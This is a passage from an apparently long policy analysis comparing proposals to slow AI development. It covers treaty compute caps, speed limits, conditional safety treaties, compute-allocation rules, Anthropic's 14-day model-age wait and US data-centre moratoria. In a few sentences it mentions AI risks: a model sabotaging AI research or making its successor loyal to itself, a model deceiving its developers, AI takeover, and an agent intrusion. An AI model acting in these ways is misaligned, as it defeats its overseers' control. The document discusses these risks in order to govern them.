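One of their entries gives a firmer limit than its source does. They list a strict cap of 10^25 FLOP for the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which describes 10^25 as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite and says that crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny". Al Ramiah and colleagues do want hardware that halts any run above a limit, but they don't commit to a number, and they suggest that a panel of experts could revise the limits regularly. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the later entry may be closer to what the group intended.

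The highest proposed cap, a ban on training above 10^27 FLOP, appears in both *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. It is a thousand times the 10^24 FLOP cap in the treaty that Miotti drafted in 2023. If a run at 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars, one at 10^27 would cost about a billion at the same price per operation. Raising the cap that far would exempt modest startups and restrict only the richest companies and governments.

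*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes another treaty draft, by Tolga Bilge. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could develop models trained with more than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Proposal | Licence, monitoring or other duties above | Ban above | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | None |
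| Bilge | 10^23 FLOP (joint laboratory only) | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Not given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Number left open | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

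The numbers are not perfectly comparable because the proposals count compute differently. When a developer distils one model from another, Aguirre counts the teacher's training as well as the student's, while the EU counts only the student's. If a company spends 8 × 10^26 FLOP on a teacher and 3 × 10^26 on a student, each run is below 10^27, but the student's total under Aguirre's rule is 1.1 × 10^27, so the student would be illegal. Keep the Future Human also counts the training of every earlier AI system whose output went into the model, stopping only where a person made a significant change. This prevents developers from avoiding the cap by splitting training between models, but someone would have to keep records for the whole chain.

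Aguirre's example also starts without a treaty. The US government, citing national security, would ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would go to companies based in the United States, doing business there, or using chips made there.

### Why some proposals also limit speed

The MIRI draft restricts the speed of unmonitored chips to slow secret training. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is meant to restrict how much computing power a finished AI can use at once. It applies to inference, which a cap on training doesn't cover, because a million copies of a model working together might be dangerous even if a single copy is harmless.

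Aguirre's limit would let a cluster run a very large number of copies of a model like DeepSeek-V3. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so it needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations for each token. A cluster at the limit could in theory process about 1.4 billion tokens a second, enough for 27 million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Chips usually achieve only a fraction of their top speed in inference, but even 5% would be enough for more than a million copies. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident probably used a tiny part of the compute that the limit allows.

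A speed limit also gives inspectors time. The shortest possible duration of a training run is:

time = C / (n × s × u)

Here C is the compute in FLOP, n is the number of chips, s is the top speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u is the share of that speed they achieve. An H100 has a top speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, so a cluster of 10,000 running at a realistic 40% of that speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 253,000 seconds, or three days. The table compares large clusters with the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

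| Hardware | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s at full speed | 7 days | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 H100s at 40% | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s at 40% | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Ten thousand H100s would cost about $300 million, based on the price Scher and colleagues give for 16. A government that owned them and decided to break the MIRI agreement could train an illegal model in about three days. Diplomats could not respond that fast, so inspectors would need to be on site beforehand, as the draft requires. If the cap were 10^27 FLOP, the same cluster would have to run for eight years to reach it. A higher cap gives the world longer to notice a violation but less protection against dangerous models that need little compute.

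*A Narrow Path* pairs its high training cap with a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly the top speed of 10,000 H100s, which provides more warning. Any cluster within this limit would need at least three years to exceed the training cap. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, the minimum would be less than four months. This protection works only if a developer cannot secretly combine several clusters, each within the limit, to train one model.

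### A treaty that depends on safety assessments

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that would use a compute threshold only to select which models to examine. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models, such as CAISI in the United States, would set the threshold. Developers of models above it would undergo audits of their security and management, and an institute or another public body would test each model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would cover civilian and military models, and Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership essential.

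A company that wants to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need an exception from the cap under the MIRI draft. The conditional treaty would let it start training and continue as long as the assessments go well.

A conditional threshold does less harm than a cap if it is set too low. The developer of a harmless model would have to pay for an unnecessary audit, whereas a cap would stop it from training the model at all, and the public would lose whatever good the model would have done. Governments could therefore set a conditional threshold well below the level at which they would accept a ban.

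The weak point in the proposal by Scholefield and colleagues is that it doesn't specify whether a pause follows when the assessments are inconclusive. They write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but also that a pause follows if the institutes "determine" that it does. An institute with mixed evidence would not be convinced that the model was safe, but it would not have determined that the model was dangerous either.

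Evidence about whether a model is dangerous is likely to be mixed. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. They also cite Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that can't answer difficult biology questions is probably no help in making a biological weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. To settle the question, he suggests something like a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with the model's help. Such a trial would take time. If developers could carry on until it finished, the treaty's restrictions might come too late. If they had to wait for it, the treaty could stop them for as long as a cap would.

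The conditional treaty also requires more trust between rivals. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. The United States would have to trust Chinese assessors who said a Chinese model was safe, and China would have to trust American assessors about American models. Each government would be judging companies it wanted to succeed. Hostile governments might find it easier to agree on how many operations a cluster had performed than on whether a model was likely to escape human control.

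The two approaches can be combined, and the MIRI draft already does this to some extent. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, its technical body can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities, much as the institutes could. The cap is also meant to be temporary. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over many years and there are strong controls on misuse. A negotiator who found 10^24 FLOP too strict could keep this structure and raise the cap, leaving a wider range of models to the assessors.

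### Whether to exempt an international project

Some supporters of a cap want one institution to be free to exceed it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual work. Member countries would jointly support the consortium and share the benefits, and narrow AI development could continue elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately did not address whether a moratorium on advanced AI development outside the consortium is politically feasible.

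In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed combining the consortium with a global compute cap. The consortium's staff would need security clearances and would work in closed facilities on an isolated network. Because the cap would stop everyone else from building very powerful AI, the consortium could study how to control it without racing anyone.

The best argument for the exemption is that somebody has to find out how to make powerful AI safe, and weak systems may not reveal the problems that appear in strong ones. The 2023 treaty lets its agency lift the moratorium only if it has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI safely. It is hard to see how anyone could collect that evidence if nobody may train a model above 10^24 FLOP, so the ban could become permanent even if the problem was solvable. A consortium without competitors could spend five years on an experiment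 that a company would finish in a month. Countries that expected a share of the results would also have less reason to start secret projects.

Opponents reply that an international laboratory would not remove the reason for a cap. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as an alternative to a halt because nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". A consortium without rivals would be under less pressure to hurry, but it could still build something it cannot control. Its models would also be an obvious target for spies. A rule without exceptions is also easier to defend, because once one laboratory may exceed the cap, every government can ask why its own may not. Scholefield and colleagues also refuse to exempt an international research institute from their treaty, although it could still train large models if it passed the required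 assessments.

How much the exemption would help research depends on whether the treaty allows research on existing models. Under the MIRI draft, safety researchers could keep studying the dozens of models already trained above 10^24 FLOP, so they would not need a consortium until they had learned what they could from them. The 2023 treaty would ban possessing or using those models, which makes the case for an exempt laboratory much stronger. Letting researchers keep existing models would meet some of that need without anyone training a more dangerous one.

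That would not be enough if the hardest problems appear only in systems more capable than any that exist. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project and a proven record in alignment research among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions. Under their plan, the project would start after researchers had made most of the progress that the consortium's supporters expect the project to make.

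As a compromise, Bilge's draft would let a joint laboratory train models with up to 250 times as much compute as anyone else, capped at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory could then learn from larger systems without being allowed to build a superintelligence at any scale it liked, though someone would still have to decide that the cap was safe.

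## Rules on how a developer divides its compute

Another kind of rule would let a developer own as many chips as it could afford, but would limit how it uses them to make its models more capable. Such a rule would cover work that a cap on the size of a training run misses. Before a developer trains a new model, it runs many small experiments to find better methods, generates training data, and has AI agents do some of the research. Each job may use far less than 10^24 FLOP, but together they can produce a lot of progress.

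AI Futures Project, the group behind the monthly ceiling on risk, proposed three rules in August 2026 on how companies divide their compute. The first would make companies spend all their compute on customers for a while. The second would set minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, and the third would restrict which models may help with AI research. The group recommends adopting the second or the third, but not both. It is confident that strict limits should apply by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI, a milestone it calls "Automated Coder". Its members disagree about whether to impose strict limits before that milestone, and their median forecasts for it range from 2027 to 2030.

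### A temporary duty to serve only customers

Under the simplest rule, a company could use its chips only to run existing models for outside customers, and would have to leave any spare chips idle. It would keep earning revenue, but it could not train a new model or run experiments.

AI Futures Project sees this rule as a stopgap while governments prepare something better, and points out two weaknesses. A company that expected the rule could generate a large stock of training data in advance and use it once the rule ended. Its engineers could also keep looking for more efficient ways to run models, since they can think of ideas without AI. A third problem is that the rule would stop safety research that needs a lot of compute. An exception for safety work would require inspectors to distinguish it from capability research, which is hard to do quickly.

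The June 2026 essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pauses do not maximise the time available at the most critical levels of capability. It favours restrictions on AI research compute that change as AI develops, and a tax on deploying models above a certain capability. The tax would discourage some of the customer use that AI Futures Project wants to encourage. Discouraging this use makes sense if the worry includes mass unemployment, which the essay gives as one reason to slow down, but less sense if the main danger comes from building stronger models.

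### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The second rule would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses half of them for capability research, though the real share will vary between companies. Under the rule, 70,000 chips would serve customers and 25,000 would do safety research, leaving 5,000 for capability research, a tenfold cut. If the company had started with 20% on capability research, the cut would be only fourfold.

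A tenfold cut in compute need not make progress ten times slower. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gave up a large share of its compute would lose less ground than one might expect. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that this spillover is equivalent to another 5% of compute. In the example, the company would then progress as if it had 10,000 chips for capability research, so the effective cut is fivefold.

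The limit also allows more chips as a company grows. If the company doubled its chips every year, its 5% would be back to 50,000 chips after about three years and four months. AI Futures Project would have the government measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. A promise based on a fixed amount of compute covers a smaller share as the company grows. OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered 20% of the compute it had secured by then, so if its compute grew tenfold, the pledge would cover only 2% of the new total.

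To meet a minimum share for customers, a company needs enough customers. If they needed only 40,000 of its chips, the company would have to cut prices until they used the required 70,000, or get rid of some chips. A research laboratory with no product could hardly comply. The rule would therefore favour companies that already sell a lot of AI, regardless of whose research is more dangerous.

A company can also do research by serving customers. It could supply its model to an outside firm to generate training data, then buy the data. It could also train its next model on its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data or anything else they retain from serving customers. Auditors would check that customers were real and that the company kept to these agreements.

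### Why the safety research would be public

Most AI research is probably a mixture of safety and capability work, according to AI Futures Project, and the company doing it knows much more about it than a regulator does. A rule that simply required "safety research" would encourage companies to relabel the work they already wanted to do.

Requiring publication would make this less profitable. Suppose a company spends $10 million of compute on an experiment that finds a better way to train models. Keeping the method secret would give it an advantage over its rivals, but if it has to publish, they get the method for free. The regulator only has to decide whether the company published the experiment, not whether it was really about safety.

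The drawback is that some useful safety research depends on secrets. A company that wants to know whether its newest model will deceive its developers should test that model, with the code the company uses. If publishing the experiment would reveal the model's design, the company may test an older or simpler model instead, and the results may not apply to the new one.

AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, so low that it would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability research. Companies would publish all results, and all code except types agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for more exceptions, but companies would have to publish any progress on capabilities. The share would rise to about 25% once the arrangement was producing safety research without much capability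 research. Until then the rule would be much weaker, because with 70% for customers and 5% for safety, the company in the example could still use 25,000 chips for capability research, half as many as before.

A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety organisations. AI Futures Project would let a company keep its research private instead of publishing it, while auditors checked that the research concerned safety and estimated how much it would improve the company's models. This would protect secrets, but the auditors would have to make the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

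Neither method guarantees that the research is good. A company could run large, uninformative experiments on 25,000 chips and keep its best researchers on capability work.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether the extra safety compute has to come from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a regulator who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe but can impose only a limited loss of service on customers and a limited delay on each new capability. Taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

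In Gan's main example, moving compute from customers to safety, with more moved early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it would be 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it would be 25%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. This challenges the 70/25 rule, which takes nearly all its safety compute from capability research if customers already have a large share. But the result depends on safety compute being very productive and on the limits Gan places on delay. A regulator willing to accept a longer delay could cut capability research further than the model allows.

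### A maximum share for capability research

In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) of AI Futures Project revised the idea. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposes that companies regularly publish an audited account of how they use their compute, then reduce the share that goes to capability research. It includes an example of a company before and after such a change.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
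|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A cap on the share of compute used for capability research avoids the problem of finding enough customers, because a laboratory with no product could comply by doing more safety research or leaving chips idle. The August proposal would have companies agree not to train on customer data, while this version counts any customer use that feeds into training as capability work. Under a 15% limit, a company that trained on customer use that took up 2% of its compute would have 13% left for other capability work.

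Larsen and Dean also count mixed research as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, so a company gains nothing by adding a safety question to an ordinary experiment. But the definition would also discourage good safety research that happens to make models more useful, because that research would compete with capability work for the same small share of compute. Larsen and Dean concede that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline.

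A longer version by Dean and Larsen (2026), published on its own website, suggests that each report describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not improve capabilities, in order to expose false labels. Projects that use more compute would be more likely to be sampled. If a tenth of the compute under that label went to capability work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If the share was only 1%, the chance would be 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capability work from the company's description.

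Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error in these accounts to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of total compute, the error exceeds the 5% that the 70/25 rule allows for capability research, and a company could use 11%, more than double its limit, without anyone being sure it had broken the rule. Under a 15% limit, the same error would let it use 21%, which is 40% over the limit.

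The most definite estimate of such a rule's effect is for this 15% limit. Larsen and Dean "roughly estimate" that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves its own successors, by a year. They think a year's delay is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's international agreement.

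In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues follow IFP's conditional approach and would begin a similar shift only after automated research passed a danger threshold. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, partly because governments may do it badly. If the danger appears quickly, however, much of the year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain may be gone before the shift starts.

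### Letting only older models help with AI research

The third rule from August would let a company use AI in its research only if that AI had finished training at least nine months earlier. The company could still train and sell new models, and the rule would not restrict how it divides its compute. The rule would slow the cycle in which each new model helps to build the next one.

A simple example shows how the effect depends on the speed of that cycle. Suppose developing the next model would take 12 months with the help of the older models that the rule allows, and the newest model would make the work s times as fast. If the company has to wait w months before using the newest model, development takes:

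time = w + (12 − w) / s

| How much the newest model speeds up the work | No wait | 14 days | 90 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 10.9 months | 11.0 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| 2 times | 6.0 months | 6.2 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 times | 1.2 months | 1.6 | 3.9 | 9.3 |

If the newest model helps only a little, a nine-month wait delays the company by less than a month. If the model makes research ten times as fast, the same wait delays the company by about eight months. AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept the rule without expecting it to cause much delay. In the group's modelling, the rule also allows faster progress than the minimum shares do while models are weaker, and slower progress once they are stronger, when the group considers extra time most useful.

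The rule would also delay a model's first chance to sabotage AI research or make its successor loyal to itself. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them in their own research, so outsiders would have time to find problems. But a nine-month delay in research use would not protect the public from a model that was dangerous to release.

The rule would need to define clearly when a model finishes training, because companies often keep improving a model after its release. If updates did not restart the nine-month wait, a company could turn an old model into a much better one and use it immediately. If every update restarted the wait, a company that fixed a security flaw in its research assistant could not use the assistant for nine months.

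Auditors would have to decide whether a particular use of AI counted as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this. It would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would remove these exemptions if companies abused them. Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would also need to know what all of a company's chips were doing. Otherwise the company could run a forbidden model on hidden chips. It could also use a rival's new model, or bring in research that its own new model had done for an outside customer.

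### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a version of the model-age rule with a much shorter wait. It will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors (Global News, *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*). Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. He said Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next.

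METR reported that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If the newest model alone doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would delay its successor by about a week, and a 90-day wait by about six weeks. The real effect of the 14 days is probably smaller, because the older models still available provide some of the help that METR measured. Two weeks is enough time to run some tests and stop if they go badly, but the wait does little to slow research otherwise.

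In the other step, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. According to Global News, the delay let Anthropic move more staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a benefit even if the next model arrives only slightly later.

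The model may arrive less than six weeks late, however, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. Lifland calls the result a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that can produce a sudden jump in capability when training begins. Rivals or foreign governments could also steal the improvements before then. Anthropic could avoid much of this by using less compute for capability experiments during the delay, and an audited account of its compute would let other companies check that it had done so.

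## Limits on electricity use and data-centre construction

Auditing a company's compute is useful only if the auditors can find out what its chips are doing. Regulators can enforce a limit on electricity use or construction without knowing this, because utilities already meter power and anyone can see a data centre being built. But most politicians who propose these limits are worried about electricity bills, water and noise. A rule that solves those problems may do nothing about dangerous AI, and one bill before Congress could even make data centres easier to build.

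Governments can limit data centres in four ways. They can cap energy use, ban or pause construction, refuse or delay grid connections, or make owners pay the full cost of their electricity supply.

Of the proposed limits, a ceiling on energy use is the closest to a true power cap and the least developed. The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE), a US group that wants to end economic growth for the sake of the environment, has drafted a set of bills called the *Steady State Economy Act*. One is a Natural Resources and Electricity Cap-and-Trade Act. In a cap-and-trade system, the government sets a total, divides it into allowances and lets companies trade the ones they don't use. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) apply the idea to AI, mainly to reward efficiency. They argue that the industry's preference for scale has shut out academics and smaller companies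 and increased environmental harm.

Tradable allowances are a poor way to prevent a dangerous training run, because the richest developers could buy most of them and keep increasing the size of the largest run while total use stayed within the cap. Trading makes sense for cutting pollution at low cost, since it doesn't matter which factory makes the cut.

Of the three instruments, US politicians have argued most about pausing construction, which a bill from Bernie Sanders justifies by the risks of AI itself. The other two mostly address electricity bills and grid reliability. For example, Senator Adam Schiff's Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act would make users of more than 50 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Senate bill would make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* (2026), these users would also have to arrange new generation and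 be able to reduce their demand before connecting to the transmission grid.

| Instrument | Example | Main aims | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on energy use | CASSE's electricity cap-and-trade act | Environment | Campaign group's draft |
| Pause on construction | Sanders's moratorium bill, S. 4214 | AI risk, jobs, bills, environment | Bill in Congress |
| Pause on construction | New York's Executive Order 62 | Bills, grid, water, noise | In force |
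| Conditions on grid connection | Schiff's bill | Bills, reliability | Bill in Congress |
| Duty to pay for supply | Tennessee's Data Center Cost Responsibility Act | Bills | Law |

### What a gigawatt can train

Two assumptions are enough to convert power into training compute. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling might double that to 1.4 kilowatts. The chip might achieve 40% of its top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. The compute for a run is then:

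C = (P / p) × s × u × t

Here P is the site's power in watts, p the power per chip including overhead, s the chip's top speed, u the share of that speed it achieves, and t the time in seconds. A site of 1 gigawatt (a billion watts) can run about 714,000 H100s. Together they perform about 2.8 × 10^20 operations per second, so they reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed training caps, in about 41 days.

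| Site | H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megawatts | 14,000 | 2 days | 20 days | 205 days | 5.6 years |
| 50 megawatts | 36,000 | 20 hours | 8 days | 82 days | 2.2 years |
| 1 gigawatt | 714,000 | 1 hour | 10 hours | 4 days | 41 days |

Most US proposals apply only to data centres of at least 20 or 50 megawatts. Those thresholds make sense for protecting the grid, but they are far too high to enforce the stricter compute caps. A site just under 20 megawatts could exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about two days and the EU threshold in about three weeks. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would need only about 3 megawatts. The limit on computing speed in *A Narrow Path* corresponds to about 14 megawatts of H100s.

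A fixed power cap also allows more computation each year as chips become more efficient. Suppose each year's new chips perform 40% more operations per watt. If a developer replaced its chips annually, the time it needed to reach 10^27 FLOP at the same 1-gigawatt site would fall from 41 days to 29 after one year, 15 after three and 8 after five. To keep the time at 41 days, the regulator would have to cut the cap by 29% a year, down to 186 megawatts by the fifth year. With each cut, the owner would have to switch off part of a data centre that was legal when it was built.

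Another problem is that a power meter can't distinguish training from inference. Suppose a company uses 300 megawatts of a 1-gigawatt site for training and 700 for customers, and a new law halves the site's power. The company could keep all 300 megawatts for training and cut its service to customers from 700 to 200. It would lose revenue but still finish its next model on time. Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?* reports that demand from the everyday use of models is growing faster than demand from training. If so, a cap on total power would increasingly limit work that its safety-minded supporters did not want to restrict, unless a second rule controlled how the company divided its remaining power.

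### The federal moratorium bill

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, S. 4214. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsors the House version, H.R. 9442. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, describes the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill's findings quote predictions of mass unemployment and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

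The bill would ban building new AI data centres and upgrading existing ones from the day it became law. Builders could not finish sites they had already started, but existing data centres could keep running.

The moratorium bill S. 4214 would cover a facility that meets either of two tests, only one of which has a 20-megawatt threshold. The first test covers any facility used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", whatever its power. This could include a 3-megawatt cluster like DeepSeek's, but the bill does not define "at scale", so a court might have to decide. The second test covers a facility of more than 20 megawatts if it can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. Dense racks and liquid cooling are typical of AI hardware, so this test would cover a building designed for AI even if its owner claimed it had another purpose. It would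 also cover a scientific computing centre that met these criteria but never trained a language model.

The ban on upgrades would probably cover replacing old server racks with new ones, because the bill counts equipment and server racks as part of a data centre. Better chips allow more computing within a power cap, and the ban would close much of that loophole. But the bill doesn't define "upgrading" either, and an owner who swapped a few failed chips for newer ones could call it a repair.

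The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed one or more laws that met three conditions and expressly ended it:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release. It has to check that each product works safely and doesn't endanger working families' health, people's privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity".
- Workers benefit from the economic gains of AI, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth.
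- Data centres built or upgraded afterwards do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no government subsidy, create union jobs, and need the approval of the communities they affect.

Read literally, these conditions may be impossible to meet. A data centre that draws any power from a gas plant adds to climate change, and no law can guarantee that AI won't displace workers. In practice Congress would decide how fully the conditions had to be met, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. The conditions work better as an opening offer, because technology companies that could not expand until the rules existed would have a reason to accept rules they would otherwise oppose.

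The first condition is a stricter version of the safety duties in current law, but it applies to products before release. It would not cover a model still in testing, such as the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

Enforcement is also weak. The secretary of energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and refuse future permits to companies that broke the rules, but the bill sets no fine or prison term. The secretary would publish quarterly reports on each site's energy, water, emissions, noise and wages. The bill does not require the reports to cover how much compute the site contains or what its owner trains there, the information a safety regulator would need most.

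To stop developers from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres in any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws, so at first the ban would cover nearly the whole world. It would be one of the strictest limits on compute in any bill before Congress, and in some ways stricter than the moratorium. But it would apply only to hardware under US jurisdiction, so China could keep building data centres with its own chips.

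The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber when the sponsors introduced it (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, carried by PBS News, 2026). The Democratic victory in November improves its chances of a hearing, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January and would still need Republican votes.

### New York's pause and other moratoria

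On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Executive Order 62, the first US statewide moratorium of its kind. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), it pauses only the discretionary environmental permits that one state department issues, and only for data centres capable of using 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until another department finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul has said this will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

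New York's order does not affect existing data centres or projects whose permit applications were already complete. According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, local authorities can still issue their own permits, and the order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. Those exemptions suit a rule about bills and water, but a rule about AI risk would need a much more tightly drafted research exemption, because training a new kind of model is research.

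Hochul's stated reasons for the order were higher utility bills, water supplies and noise. In May she had ruled out "a flat-out moratorium", according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). The number and size of the 30 pending applications helped change her mind. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that the grid operator's queue held nearly 12 gigawatts of requests in May, more than 8 of which had arrived in 2025. Twelve gigawatts could power about 8.6 million H100s. But developers abandon many such requests, and The News Minute's *New York imposes a one year data center moratorium as concerns grow* reports that the state had not yet attracted the largest data centres. The order has probably delayed some projects, such as a 500-megawatt site in Genesee County, without slowing any frontier developer much.

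A stricter moratorium may follow, because the state legislature passed a bill in June that would cover data centres of 20 megawatts or more. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it by 23 November. She has until the end of the year to decide. The industry has come to prefer her order to the bill. When Hochul signed the order, Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, said twelve months was "far too long", according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). By October, she called the governor's position "pretty moderate", while the stricter bill awaited a signature.

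Earlier in the year, Maine's legislature voted for a moratorium on approving data centres above 20 megawatts until October 2027, by 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate, as Fox News reported. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Her reason shows how hard it is to keep a pause free of exceptions when each project is expected to bring jobs to a particular place.

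At least 15 other states were considering a ban or moratorium in October, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. S&P Global describes one package of state bills that would apply until April 2027. S.B. 1018 would block local and environmental approvals, and S.B. 1020 would stop the public service commission from approving electricity contracts and rates for qualified data centres. S.B. 1020 would make S.B. 1018 harder to evade, since a building without a power contract is of little use to a developer.

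Voters like these pauses. In a Siena University poll in August, New Yorkers supported Hochul's order by two to one, and a month later 63% said they would not want a data centre near their area after the pause ended. But only 2% of likely voters in an October poll called AI data centres the most important issue in the governor's race. Because so few voters put the issue first, support could fade if a pause began to have drawbacks for them, or if data centres stopped raising their bills.

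Two older cases abroad, where governments wanted to protect land and power, suggest that such pauses end once developers can meet new terms. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, then started again in 2022 with limited allocations and stricter efficiency standards. In the meantime, developers built heavily across the border in Malaysia. In Ireland, the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin because they were taking up so much of the available supply. In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator adopted terms for new connections that require developers to match their demand with generation or storage.

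### Making data centres pay

Proposals to make data centres pay for the power infrastructure they need are the most popular in Congress and the least likely to slow AI. A large data centre may need new power lines, substations and power plants. Utilities usually spread these costs over all their customers, so households may pay for equipment that mainly serves one company, or that goes unused if the company cancels its project.

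Florida and Tennessee adopted laws in May to stop data centres from passing costs to other customers (Clean Energy Group, 2026). Florida's law also preserves local authorities' power to refuse a site. CBS News' *Data center inaction* reports that talks on Illinois's POWER Act, a broader bill that would regulate data centres' water and energy use, broke down again in the autumn session. One dispute was over whether data centres may run backup diesel generators around the clock.

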